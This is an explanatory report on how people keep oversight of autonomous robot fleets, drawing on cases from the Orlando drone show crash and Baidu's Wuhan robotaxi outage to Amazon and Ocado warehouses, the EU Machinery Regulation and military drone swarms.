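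Suppose two robots must stay at least a distance *D* apart, and their current distance is *d*. Their spare distance is *h* = *d* − *D*. The barrier condition allows them to use up this spare distance, but only at a rate proportional to how much is left:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The left side is the rate at which the spare distance changes, which is negative when the robots approach each other. The number *α* sets how late they may slow down. Since *D* is fixed, the condition amounts to a speed limit:

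closing speed ≤ *α*(*d* − *D*)

Let *D* be 2 metres and *α* be 1 per second, and let each robot try to drive towards the other at 3 metres a second.

| Distance apart | Closing speed allowed | Speed of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 10 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 8 m | 6 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 5 m | 3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 | 0 |

The filter does not intervene until two robots are 8 metres apart, then slows their approach more as the gap shrinks. If they started more than 2 metres apart, they never quite reach that limit, because each second they use up only a fraction of the remaining distance above it. Movement at right angles to the line between them doesn't count as closing speed, so they can still drive around each other. In a larger fleet, the filter applies this condition to every nearby pair and looks for the permitted command closest to the planner's.

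This guarantee is strong because the robots would keep their distance whatever planner they used, even a neural network that nobody understands. It still depends on the robots' brakes, sensors and links.

In the example, each robot must brake at 3 metres per second squared when the filter first intervenes. If it can brake at only 1, the engineer must lower *α* to one third, and the robots must start slowing when they are 20 metres apart instead of 8.

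Sensing errors and delay require more space between robots. If each robot's position may be wrong by 20 centimetres, the measured distance between two robots may be 40 centimetres too large. The worst delays that Toumieh and colleagues measured between their drones added up to 0.24 seconds, during which robots approaching each other at a combined 6 metres a second get 1.44 metres closer. To be certain of 2 metres despite both, an engineer can set the filter to 3.84 metres. That nearly doubles the distance between robots, so a floor with room for 100 at the original spacing would hold only about 27.

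Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle will stop 2 metres apart and stay there, because the condition rules out collisions but does not ensure progress. A robot with others closing in from several sides may have no permitted command. The speeds in the table also assume that both robots follow the condition. If one has a broken filter and keeps driving at 3 metres a second, the other will stop and be hit.

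In *GCBF+* (2025), Zhang, So and colleagues addressed crowding by training a neural network to supply the barrier condition for a robot and its neighbours. They simulated up to 1,024 robots, and in physical tests, drones swapped places and docked on a moving target without colliding. Their safety proof covers fleets of any size, provided the network has learned a valid condition. That is hard to confirm for every arrangement of robots, so the case for safety depends more on the tests than it would if engineers had written the condition by hand.

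### Switching to a simple controller

Engineers can also have a simpler program take over when the complex software goes wrong. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described this design, known as Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple one, which engineers have checked thoroughly, stands ready. A third program decides which of them is in control.

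Suppose the simple controller for a warehouse robot only brakes in a straight line. At 4 metres a second, braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 4 metres to stop. The deciding program runs ten times a second, so the robot covers 0.4 metres between checks. If the robot has at least 4.4 metres of clear floor ahead, the complex controller can safely stay in control until the next check. With any less, the program must switch to the simple controller at once, because by the next check the robot may not have enough room to stop.

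Engineers then have to verify only the braking, the program that decides when to brake, and the sensors that measure the clear floor. They can update the complex controller every week without repeating that work. Performance drops somewhat, because the program will sometimes brake when the complex controller would have steered around the obstacle.

The design also assumes that a robot is safe once it brakes. This is normally true in an aisle where all the robots follow the same rules. On a road, braking protects a car from what is ahead, but the car can still be hit from behind.

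### Keeping a fallback open during a slow review

Some situations are too unusual for a simple rule, yet a robot in motion can't wait for a long deliberation. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues dealt with this in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). Their system works in three steps:

1. A fast detector compares what the robot is observing with its past experience and flags anything unusual.
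2. A language model, which is much slower, considers whether the unusual thing matters and which fallback to use.
3. Until the answer arrives, the planner allows only movements that keep the fallbacks within reach.

The third step matters most for oversight because it works just as well if the slow reviewer is a person. The robot needs only an upper limit on how long the review may take.

Suppose a delivery drone detects something odd with six minutes of battery left and the nearest landing site two minutes away. It can hover for up to four minutes while someone looks at the problem. That covers even the 162 seconds that Mutzenich and colleagues give for an unexplained failure. With only four minutes of battery, the drone can wait just two, and should then leave for the landing site even if no one has answered. Better still, it could fly towards the site while it waits, which would lose a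 few minutes if the answer is "carry on".

For a car or truck, keeping a fallback available may mean staying in the lane next to the hard shoulder or slowing down before a long bridge. Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway if no specialist answers, so they need a suitable place to do so throughout the review.

A fleet can still run out of fallbacks if each robot plans on using the same one without accounting for the others. If fifty drones rely on the same landing site, and it can take one every ten seconds, the last has to wait more than eight minutes. A dispatcher can prevent this by reserving a place for each drone, just as it reserves stretches of floor in a warehouse.

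### The Orlando drone show

On the evening of 21 December 2024, Sky Elements set out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, beside Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, for a holiday light show. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* reports that about five of them did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, and with about five minutes to go, all 500 drones were on the network.

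The crew then restarted the whole fleet to prepare it for the show. Afterwards, every drone showed a green status except two, which the crew removed. The pilot armed the rest and started the countdown.

A green status evidently did not mean that the drones had the right instructions. According to the NTSB, nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was misaligned. The drones did not rise in even layers as planned. They shifted position as they lit up and moved to form the first picture, and some collided. Many fell, and one flew towards the audience. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that a drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and that he needed open-heart surgery.

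The safety boundary was in the wrong place too. Someone had entered the show's direction incorrectly, which rotated the whole layout by 7 degrees and brought the outer geofence too close to the audience. The rotation moved each point about 1.2 metres for every 10 metres it was from the centre. The fence also had a buffer of 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, which let a stray drone travel 4 metres further before the fence took effect.

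After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and their data and decided to let the show finish, judging that this was safest for the audience. Pausing would have taken several steps, and the crew would then have had to bring the drones home from wherever they were. The remaining drones completed the show and landed without further trouble.

The NTSB has since finished its investigation. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local television report from September, gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the centre of the show over the launch site. The centre was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths. The misalignment also brought the show about 18 metres closer to spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The company had reduced the wide buffer to 1 metre twelve days earlier, but the pilot's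 laptop still had the old setting.

The preliminary report focused on the unsent file, and this account on the misplaced centre. These may be parts of the same mistake, if the unsent file would have matched the paths to the drones' real positions.

Pilot error explains how the wrong numbers got in, but not why the software let 498 drones take off with them. A program could have compared each drone's position on the ground with the start of its flight path. This check would have shown a 5-metre error across almost the whole fleet at once, even though each drone was working properly. The program could also have checked that every drone had the same version of the show.

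The pilot's decision is harder to judge. Drones hovering in a half-formed picture will not collide if their positions are accurate, but landing them means sending some through space that others occupy. Continuing kept several hundred drones flying a layout that was too close to the crowd. No one else was hurt, but that doesn't settle which risk was greater. The decision was also partly forced, because pausing took several steps, which made it a poor emergency control.

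The 2026 waiver leaves the pilot less to decide in the moment. It allows shows of up to 1,000 drones on these conditions, among others:

- if five or more drones behave abnormally, the pilot must hold the show and land them;
- if three hit the outer geofence, one catches fire or two collide without a normal automatic response, the show must land immediately;
- a second licensed pilot must agree to the final plan and sign the checklist;
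- any change that could affect the flight paths or fences requires a new checklist.

Under this rule, the Orlando pilot would probably have had to land. A fixed rule makes sense because a person watching hundreds of lights at night is unlikely to weigh the options well in a few seconds. The rule works only if the company has already planned a landing that is safe from any point in the show.

### The Baidu outage in Wuhan

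On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, who was stuck on an elevated section of a ring road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour an automated message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

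Other passengers had very different experiences with the same emergency button. One got through in little more than ten seconds and left the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The system repeatedly hung up on another, who needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from 凤凰网科技 (ifeng's technology desk). If the fault that stops the cars also overloads or breaks the help line, passengers lose the ride and the help line at the same time.

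The police called the cause a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software, since so many cars stopped at once. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days later, states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk" stop. This explanation fits the events well, but neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed it. A city transport official promised in April to publish the findings. FintecDaily reported that by early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

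Regulators acted before the investigation was finished. In April, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. Companies could not add robotaxis, begin new trials or expand to new cities. Competitors' existing services kept running, but Baidu's service in Wuhan closed altogether. Three national agencies also told cities to review their fleets and improve safety monitoring.

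The national review finished in late June, and permits gradually resumed, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, which confirmed on 21 July that it could begin tests in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). By early August, people could again book Apollo Go cars in three districts of Wuhan. FintecDaily says the restart was limited to the outskirts, and some users there found that no car accepted their booking.

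The permit pause was a blunt kind of stop command that limited the growth of every robotaxi company in the country because of a fault at one. That was reasonable while nobody knew whether other fleets had the same weakness. It is less clear what the review achieved, because Baidu has not described the fault, so other companies can't check their systems for it.

### Where stopping is dangerous

In Orlando, a person kept the robots moving because stopping them seemed more dangerous. In Wuhan, software seems to have stopped the cars for the opposite reason. Both decisions needed to account for more than the robots' own condition, because the people at risk were mostly spectators, passengers and other drivers.

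Suppose traffic on an elevated road moves at 80 kilometres an hour. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 74 metres to stop. If a stationary robotaxi comes into view 60 metres ahead, the driver will have to swerve or will hit it. Stopping prevents the robotaxi from driving into something, but exposes it to being hit by other vehicles until somebody moves it, which in Wuhan took up to two hours.

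The better fallback depends on what has failed. A car with broken cameras may have no safer option than to stop in its lane, but one that has lost only its communication link can still sense the road, and its software can distinguish between the two failures. Zhu argued that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over. A draft national standard, completed on 16 June according to 数智研究社, would similarly require a car to manage on its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and not leave the problem to remote staff.

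Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, calls the San Francisco blackout probably the closest parallel to Wuhan. More remote agents would have helped in San Francisco, but if Wuhan's cars did lose their link, no number of agents could have moved them.

Before granting a permit, regulators could cut the link to a car on a closed road and record where it stops. They would then need to repeat the test with twenty cars at once, because a lay-by with room for only one car won't hold twenty.

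## What warehouse fleets show

A warehouse robot works on a floor that its operator has designed, and it can usually stop where it is without first moving to a safe place. This makes warehouses one of the easiest places to run a large fleet. Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025, in a network of more than 300 buildings.

### How people supervise a warehouse floor

*Late Autumn* (2026), a paper on warehouse planning software, lists commercial fleets whose robots carry whole shelves to human pickers, drive on a grid above stacked bins, climb racks or work beside pickers.

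*A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a small laboratory version with seven robots. Each robot has a camera that reads printed tags in a grid on the floor, and it estimates its position between tags from its own movement. If this estimate drifted by 1 centimetre for every metre travelled, the error would reach a metre after 100 metres without tags, but tags a metre apart would keep it to about a centimetre. One server holds every robot's plan, sends out the actions that are currently allowed and waits for robots to report that they have finished. The robots do not sense or contact one another, so they depend entirely on the server and the tags to avoid collisions.

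In Amazon warehouses where robots carry shelves, most staff work at stations around the edge of the robots' area, but someone has to go in when an item falls or a robot breaks down. Amazon explained in 2019 how it protects that person. Workers used to mark the squares where they would be working, and the traffic software sent robots around them. Amazon then introduced a vest that robots can detect from a distance, so they can keep clear without anyone marking squares. The vest's protection moves with the worker, but only if the worker is wearing it and it works.

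Workers can clear a fault without stopping the whole floor. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) proposes closing a "dead zone" around the problem while the other robots keep working. If a repair takes ten minutes, stopping 1,000 robots loses 10,000 robot-minutes of work, while a zone that stops only ten loses 100. The saving shrinks if the zone blocks a lane that many robots need.

Managers mostly watch the flow of work. Greenawalt (2025) writes in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, an article on Amazon's news site, that they monitor dozens of dashboards while dealing with breakdowns and moving staff. Amazon planned to test an AI system called Project Eluna at a Tennessee warehouse in late 2025. It predicts bottlenecks and answers questions such as where to move people, but the manager decides what to do. Physical upkeep also takes many people. Amazon says its newest type of warehouse,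 in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30 percent more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering.

Engineers supervise the fleet too, by deciding which software it runs. In *Late Autumn*, language models write changes to a warehouse planner, and the paper notes that a change reaches real robots only after an engineer understands and trusts it.

### What the building does that a supervisor cannot

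Suppose a person opens a gate and walks at 1.4 metres a second towards a robot lane 5 metres away, reaching it in 3.6 seconds. If opening the gate automatically makes the robots brake, a robot travelling at 4 metres a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared stops in 2 seconds, before the person arrives. If a supervisor instead has to see the person on a screen and press a button, the robot starts braking later. With a reaction time of 2.72 seconds, the average for drivers taking over from automation, it stops after 4.7 seconds, about a second after the person enters the lane. The gate also works at night and when the supervisor is looking at something else.

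A warehouse prevents many unusual situations. The floor is flat, the map is accurate and no cyclists appear, so robots can work for a long time without attention. A good safety record in a warehouse is therefore weak evidence that the same number of supervisors would be enough on a street.

Amazon has begun to give up some of this separation with Proteus, a robot that moves heavy carts through open areas where people work. In June 2026, the company unveiled an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Robots that share space with people have to detect those people reliably. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) recommends building sensors and computers into the site to extend what robots can perceive. A ceiling sensor could,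 for example, warn robots about someone behind a rack, but if it failed, every robot that relied on it would miss that person.

### DeepFleet: forecasting the movements of a whole floor

Amazon's DeepFleet is a set of four neural networks that predict how a floor full of robots will move. *DEEPFLEET* (2025) describes them as foundation models, meaning that they first learn a general task, in this case prediction, and engineers can later adapt them to particular jobs.

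The training data come from hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon warehouses around the world. Some carry shelves to workstations, and others carry packages to chutes. The data include each robot's position, direction and goal, and whether it is carrying anything. At any moment, a robot can move forward, turn, load, unload or wait.

Amazon wrote the software that controls these robots, so it could in principle simulate them. But Durham (2025), in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, because the fleet already uses all the available computing time to improve its plans. A trained network can quickly estimate the simulation's result.

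The four designs differ mainly in how they represent the floor:

| Design | What goes in | What it predicts | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot's last five states and actions, with the 30 nearest robots, 100 nearest floor markers and 100 nearest objects | That robot's next action | 97 million | 5 million robot-hours |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's last ten states and actions, with a snapshot of the whole floor | Each robot's next action | 840 million | 700,000 robot-hours |
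| Image-floor | The last 60 seconds of the whole floor, as images with one pixel per location | The next image | 900 million | 3 million robot-hours |
| Graph-floor | The last 4 seconds of the whole floor, as a network of locations and permitted moves | Each robot's next action and state | 13 million | 2 million robot-hours |

To make a forecast, the robot-centric model predicts an action for every robot. A simple program then applies these actions one robot at a time. Each robot reserves the locations it needs, or waits if another robot has already reserved one of them. The program passes the updated state of the floor back to the model, which predicts the next actions.

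The researchers tested all four designs on seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of the training. Each model forecast the next 60 seconds, and the researchers compared the result with what the robots had really done. Lower numbers are better:

| Design | Position error | State error | Timing error | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 8.7 m | 0.11 | 14.9 | 3.4% |
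| Robot-floor | 16.1 m | 0.23 | 6.5 | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 25.0 m | 1.58 | 48.3 | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 10.8 m | 0.75 | 21.4 | 14.2% |

Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose by getting in each other's way. If the true share is 20 percent, a forecast with a 3.4 percent error would be about 19.3 or 20.7 percent, and one with a 186.6 percent error would be about 57 percent.

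The robot-centric model did best on everything except the timing of loading and unloading. But its predicted paths were 8.7 metres from the real ones on average, even after the researchers had matched the two in time as closely as possible. The model is much better at predicting how much traffic will slow down than where a particular robot will be. Similarly, drivers often know that a road will be slow at five o'clock without knowing which cars will be on it.

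The researchers conclude that robots mostly affect their neighbours, so giving every robot a view of the whole floor wastes parameters. That is plausible, and the graph-floor model supports it by doing well with only 13 million parameters. But the robot-centric model trained on about seven times as much data as the robot-floor model, and the researchers acknowledge that the differences in size make direct comparison difficult. They also compared the four designs only with one another. Comparing them with a simple forecast, such as the usual delay on that floor at that hour, would have shown how much the networks add.

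### The claim of 10 percent better travel

When Amazon announced DeepFleet in mid-2025, it said the system would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 percent but did not explain how it had calculated the figure. *DEEPFLEET* does not measure travel time, which a model may fail to improve even if it forecasts congestion perfectly.

Amazon's descriptions of what the models do are also inconsistent. Durham, a senior manager at Amazon Robotics, writes that DeepFleet "can already help assign tasks" and steer robots around congestion, making robot use 10 percent more efficient. But he ends the same article by saying that Amazon is initially using the models to predict congestion, and that assigning tasks to robots is a longer-term goal. *DEEPFLEET* likewise describes uses in warehouses as still in development. The forecasts most likely inform some of the existing dispatcher's decisions, but these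 accounts don't establish that the networks command robots directly.

Travel time and efficiency are different measures. If a robot spends 100 seconds of a 200-second job travelling, cutting travel time by 10 percent shortens the job to 190 seconds, so the robot can do only about 5 percent more jobs.

MIT's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a network that directly decides which robots get priority. It learned by trial and error in simulated warehouses, with rewards for higher throughput. An engineer can check a forecast just by comparing it with what happens next, but has to judge whether this network's choices are good and fair to waiting robots.

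A company's plans for its robots can also change quickly. In October 2025, Greenawalt presented Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robotic arms, as a future core technology for Amazon's same-day delivery sites. In February 2026, Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, although the underlying technology would continue. The 10 percent figure also calls for caution because Amazon has not published a before-and-after comparison.

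### What a supervisor could learn from a forecast

A one-minute warning is useful for some decisions. Mutzenich and colleagues give 29 seconds as the time a remote operator takes to understand a known kind of failure, which would leave about half a minute to hold back new tasks or reroute robots. A minute is too short for someone to walk across a large building and move a broken robot.

A supervisor would also need to know where the jam will form. The congestion test measured total delay, so a model could score well by predicting too much delay in one aisle and too little in another. Before relying on the forecasts, a company should test them aisle by aisle.

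Forecasts could also help detect faults. If the model predicts that robots will lose 20 percent of their travel time and they lose 30 percent, something unusual may be happening even though each robot looks healthy. This works only for faults that were rare in the training data. If robots have always slowed down at a worn patch of floor, the forecast will already include that delay, so the comparison won't reveal it.

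Acting on forecasts makes them harder to check. If a supervisor diverts robots and no jam forms, the diversion may have worked or the forecast may have been wrong. A company could test this by acting on a random half of the less serious warnings and comparing the results. Amazon has advertised a research post to develop ways of interpreting the DeepFleet models. These methods could show a supervisor why a forecast had changed.

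### The Ocado fires at Andover and Erith

In February 2019 (on the 5th, according to the fire and security publication IFSEC Global), a fire destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England, where more than 500 robots worked on two grids. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019) describes the sequence of events, partly from Ocado's camera footage.

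| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electrical arc starts a fire while a robot is charging |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire, after the automatic detectors have missed it |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers come on while staff are trying to put the fire out |
| After 02:26 | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
| About 02:45 | Staff call the fire service |

The camera footage showed the ignition, but 34 minutes passed before anyone noticed the fire and about an hour before anyone called for help. By then, the fire was deep inside the grid. Crews from seven fire services fought it for four days, and the building was a total loss. Ocado put the cost at £100 million, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*.

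The robots' grids had no access for people, which kept firefighters away from the fire. Each grid was about 120 metres long, 80 wide and 6 high. A traditional warehouse has aisles for forklift trucks, which separate the racks and let people get closer.

The fire authority treats the five minutes without sprinklers as a significant factor. It campaigns for sprinklers and used the report to reaffirm its policy, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the footage showed that the fire grew significantly during those minutes, and the authority's position on sprinklers has no bearing on the delay in calling for help. The service would have known about the fire half an hour earlier if staff had called as soon as they saw it, and a company can make calling immediately a fixed rule.

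Within months, investigators found that a fault in a charging unit had set a robot's plastic lid alight, as BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports. Ocado said that only Andover used this first-generation charger. Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault* reports that Ocado removed the lids, which had no practical purpose, and that it added smoke detectors and planned more heat sensors. Removing the lids was probably the most reliable of these changes, because it works even if every detector fails.

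The fire at Erith on 16 July 2021 had a different cause. Ocado said three robots had collided on the grid. The software is meant to prevent collisions by clearing each robot's move into a square, so either it allowed conflicting moves or a robot was not where the software had recorded it. Those two faults need different remedies. A supervisor whose screen showed only the software's recorded positions could not have noticed a misplaced robot, but independent sensors on the grid could have detected one.

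### Injuries in robotic warehouses

Unlike fires, injuries to warehouse staff are common enough to compare across sites, but the comparisons disagree. In 2020, the investigative news organisation Reveal reported from internal Amazon records that serious injuries were about 50 percent more common at robotic warehouses than at others between 2016 and 2019. Amazon's published figures for 2022 show 15 percent fewer recordable injuries at its robotic sites than at its other sites, and 18 percent fewer injuries that caused lost working time. Researchers Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran found fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic sites but more minor ones.

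Different years and definitions explain some of this. The sites also differ in products, age and how fast people work. The choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose a robotic site has 9 injuries a year per 100 workers and a traditional one has 6, but each worker at the robotic site handles three times as many items. The robotic site then has half as many injuries per item, although each worker is more likely to get hurt. The rate per worker matters more for safety because it is the risk a person takes by doing the job.

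Warehouse robots can contribute to injuries without hitting anyone. When robots bring shelves to a worker, the worker walks less but may spend the whole shift reaching and lifting at one station. The dispatcher helps set the pace by controlling how quickly the next shelf arrives. A manager who watches only for collisions and jams will miss this, so the limits people set for a fleet should include the workload at each station.

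Companies have good reason to publish shorter travel times, which please customers and investors, but less reason to publish how often robots nearly hit someone, staff enter the robots' area or a person has to override the dispatcher. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a warehouse with few accidents has good safeguards or has been lucky.

### The supervisor in the EU Machinery Regulation

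From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will define what a supervisor of mobile robots must be able to do. It covers machinery such as warehouse robots but excludes weapons and, in general, road vehicles and aircraft.

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can carry out all its essential safety functions in its working area without constant involvement from an operator. Depending on the risks, such a machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when a supervisor is giving orders, so a manufacturer can't rely on a person to prevent a collision.

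Where a supervisory function is relevant, the rules are fairly strict:

- the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving, and whether it is safely positioned;
- the machine must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention, including impending ones;
- the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state;
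- these orders may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working;
- the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

These rules suit one machine better than a large fleet. They don't limit how many machines one person may supervise, and nobody can take in a complete view of 1,700 robots. Xu and colleagues found that pilots' awareness of faults had already fallen sharply at ten drones. A manufacturer could provide all the required information and still leave the supervisor unable to use it, so alerts will matter more than a complete view of the fleet.

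Read literally, the condition about seeing the machine also blocks the remote stop command when the cameras fail, which is when a supervisor may most want to use it. The fleet would then need another way to stop. The ban on operating without the supervisory function may provide one, if engineers treat a lost camera feed as a loss of that function. But one failed server could then halt every robot in the building, which is usually safe in a warehouse but would be expensive.

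EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirm that a July 2026 change to the EU's AI rules left the starting date unchanged. The change moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. Robots that manufacturers put on the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027 may stay on sale, so many warehouses will for years run fleets designed without the supervisor requirements.

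## What military drone swarms show

Military drone swarms are a much harder test than warehouse robots of whether a person can still overrule a fleet. A warehouse operator controls the building, the map and the radio network, whereas in a war an enemy tries to break the link between a drone and the person responsible for it, and a wrong decision can kill someone. Military swarms are also harder to study, because most of the evidence comes from manufacturers and armed forces.

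### Three meanings of "swarm"

News reports use the word "swarm" for three different arrangements. In the first, many drones attack together, but each has its own pilot. In the second, the drones follow a shared plan in which a person or a program has given each one its part. In the third, the drones divide the work among themselves after a person gives the order.

| Arrangement | What people decide | Use so far |
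|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone | Every movement | Widespread in combat |
| Shared plan | Targets and each drone's part | Mainly demonstrations |
| Drones divide the tasks | The target or area, and the order to attack | Small groups in combat in Ukraine |

Ukraine's sea drones, which have largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, are mostly remote-controlled, according to *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report by David Jeans published in Dawn. Only drones that divide tasks form a swarm in the strict sense.

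A drone may also have been used in combat when its swarm software has not. The US military has used its LUCAS attack drones in combat, but The Aviationist (2026) reported in May that a demonstration of one operator commanding a group of them was not planned until the autumn. Other projects are also at the trial stage. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes flight tests of a swarming system designed for one operator. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that uncrewed combat aircraft flew in formation and practised air combat tactics for the first time in November 2026.

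### Small swarms in Ukraine

The best-documented combat swarms use software from the company Swarmer. Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers and equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, describes a common mission against a trench, in which one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. The operator sets a target zone, the scout maps the route, and the drones decide which of them will release a bomb and when.

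These swarms are small. The Ukrainian officer who described the mission usually used three drones and knew of units that had flown eight. Swarmer had tested a swarm of 25. DARPA's OFFSET exercises involved far more robots, but not in combat.

Drone swarms also reduce staffing less than the name suggests. UNITED24 Media reports that a mission needs three people instead of nine, which is still one person per drone for a group of three.

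The Journal reports that the operator gives "the command to engage when it is spotted", meaning the enemy position, but it is not entirely clear when the operator gives this command. The operator may look at what the drones have found and then order the attack, or may give the order in advance, in which case the drones bomb the target without a person looking at it first. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in 2025 that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, which makes the first reading more likely.

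Cancelling a swarm's attack may also be harder than cancelling a single drone's. Swarmer's drones can adjust if one fails, for example because its battery runs out. If an operator disabled one bomber to stop an attack, the other might take over its task, so a cancellation has to reach the whole group.

### Five drones and one tank

In 2026, the drone software company Auterion demonstrated an attack by five drones on a working British tank from the Cold War at a farm in Maryland. Katrina Manson described the demonstration for Bloomberg, and InternetUA (2026) published the report in Ukrainian.

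The operator saw the tank through the lead drone's camera, zoomed in and marked five places on the tank, one for each drone. The operator then lifted a red safety cover and pressed a single button, and from then on the drones steered themselves. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, flew the remaining 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another, and one drone caught fire.

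This was unusually specific approval before action. But the operator had approved an attack on a tank, not a location, and the drones would have followed the tank if it had moved. At an assumed 20 metres a second, the drones needed ten seconds to cover the distance. In that time, a tank driving at 5 metres a second could have moved 50 metres, perhaps next to people the operator had never seen.

In describing the strike, Manson mentions no way to call it off. If there was one, and someone had stepped out from behind the tank halfway through the flight, the operator would have had five seconds to use it. An operator who reacted in 2.72 seconds, the average for drivers in the takeover studies, would have had just over two seconds left. That might have been enough if the operator was still watching and the link still worked.

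Auterion's drones in Ukraine also attack autonomously, but each flies alone. Lorenz Meier, the company's chief executive, told Manson that a human commander always checks a target chosen by AI before the drone strikes. He added that the technology can already work without this check and that whether to use it that way is a political decision.

A Pentagon trial in June 2026 shows why human review of targets matters. In the trial, part of a competition to develop autonomous swarms called Swarm Forge, drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area, and the commanders rejected those targets. A Pentagon official thought the software had reverted to earlier training, in which it learned to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert.

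The commanders' refusal worked because the drones needed their consent. The area limit evidently did not stop the software from proposing vehicles outside it, although a simple separate program could have rejected those proposals automatically. A correct refusal in a trial also does not show how well the same commanders would judge their fiftieth proposal under fire.

### Shield AI's trial in Oklahoma

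Also in 2026, the American company Shield AI used its Hivemind software to coordinate two types of drone over Oklahoma. Several Hornets, fast strike drones made by Destinus, flew with a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that relayed messages between them and the ground. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* reports that the drones received their mission plans before launch and changes to them during the flight.

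Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* gives more detail on what appears to be the same trial. A Hornet received a new target location from the V-BAT and planned its own route there, without anyone editing it by hand. The Hornets also coordinated a practice attack. The operator had defined the targets and kept the decision to engage.

| | Trench mission, Ukraine | Tank, Maryland | Practice attack, Oklahoma |
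|---|---|---|---|
| What the person saw | Not reported | Picture from the lead drone | Not reported |
| What the person approved | A target zone and an attack | One point on the tank for each drone | The targets and the decision to engage |
| What the drones decided | Route, timing and which one dropped its bomb | Steering over the last 200 m | Routes, timing and formation |
| What could change afterwards | Not reported | Nothing reported | Targets and mission plans |
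| Whether recall was possible | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

A drone that can receive a new target can presumably receive an order to return. But Shield AI doesn't report trying this or explain what the Hornets would have done if the relay had failed. Military buyers could ask companies to demonstrate a cancelled attack, which would provide much better evidence of human control than a hit.

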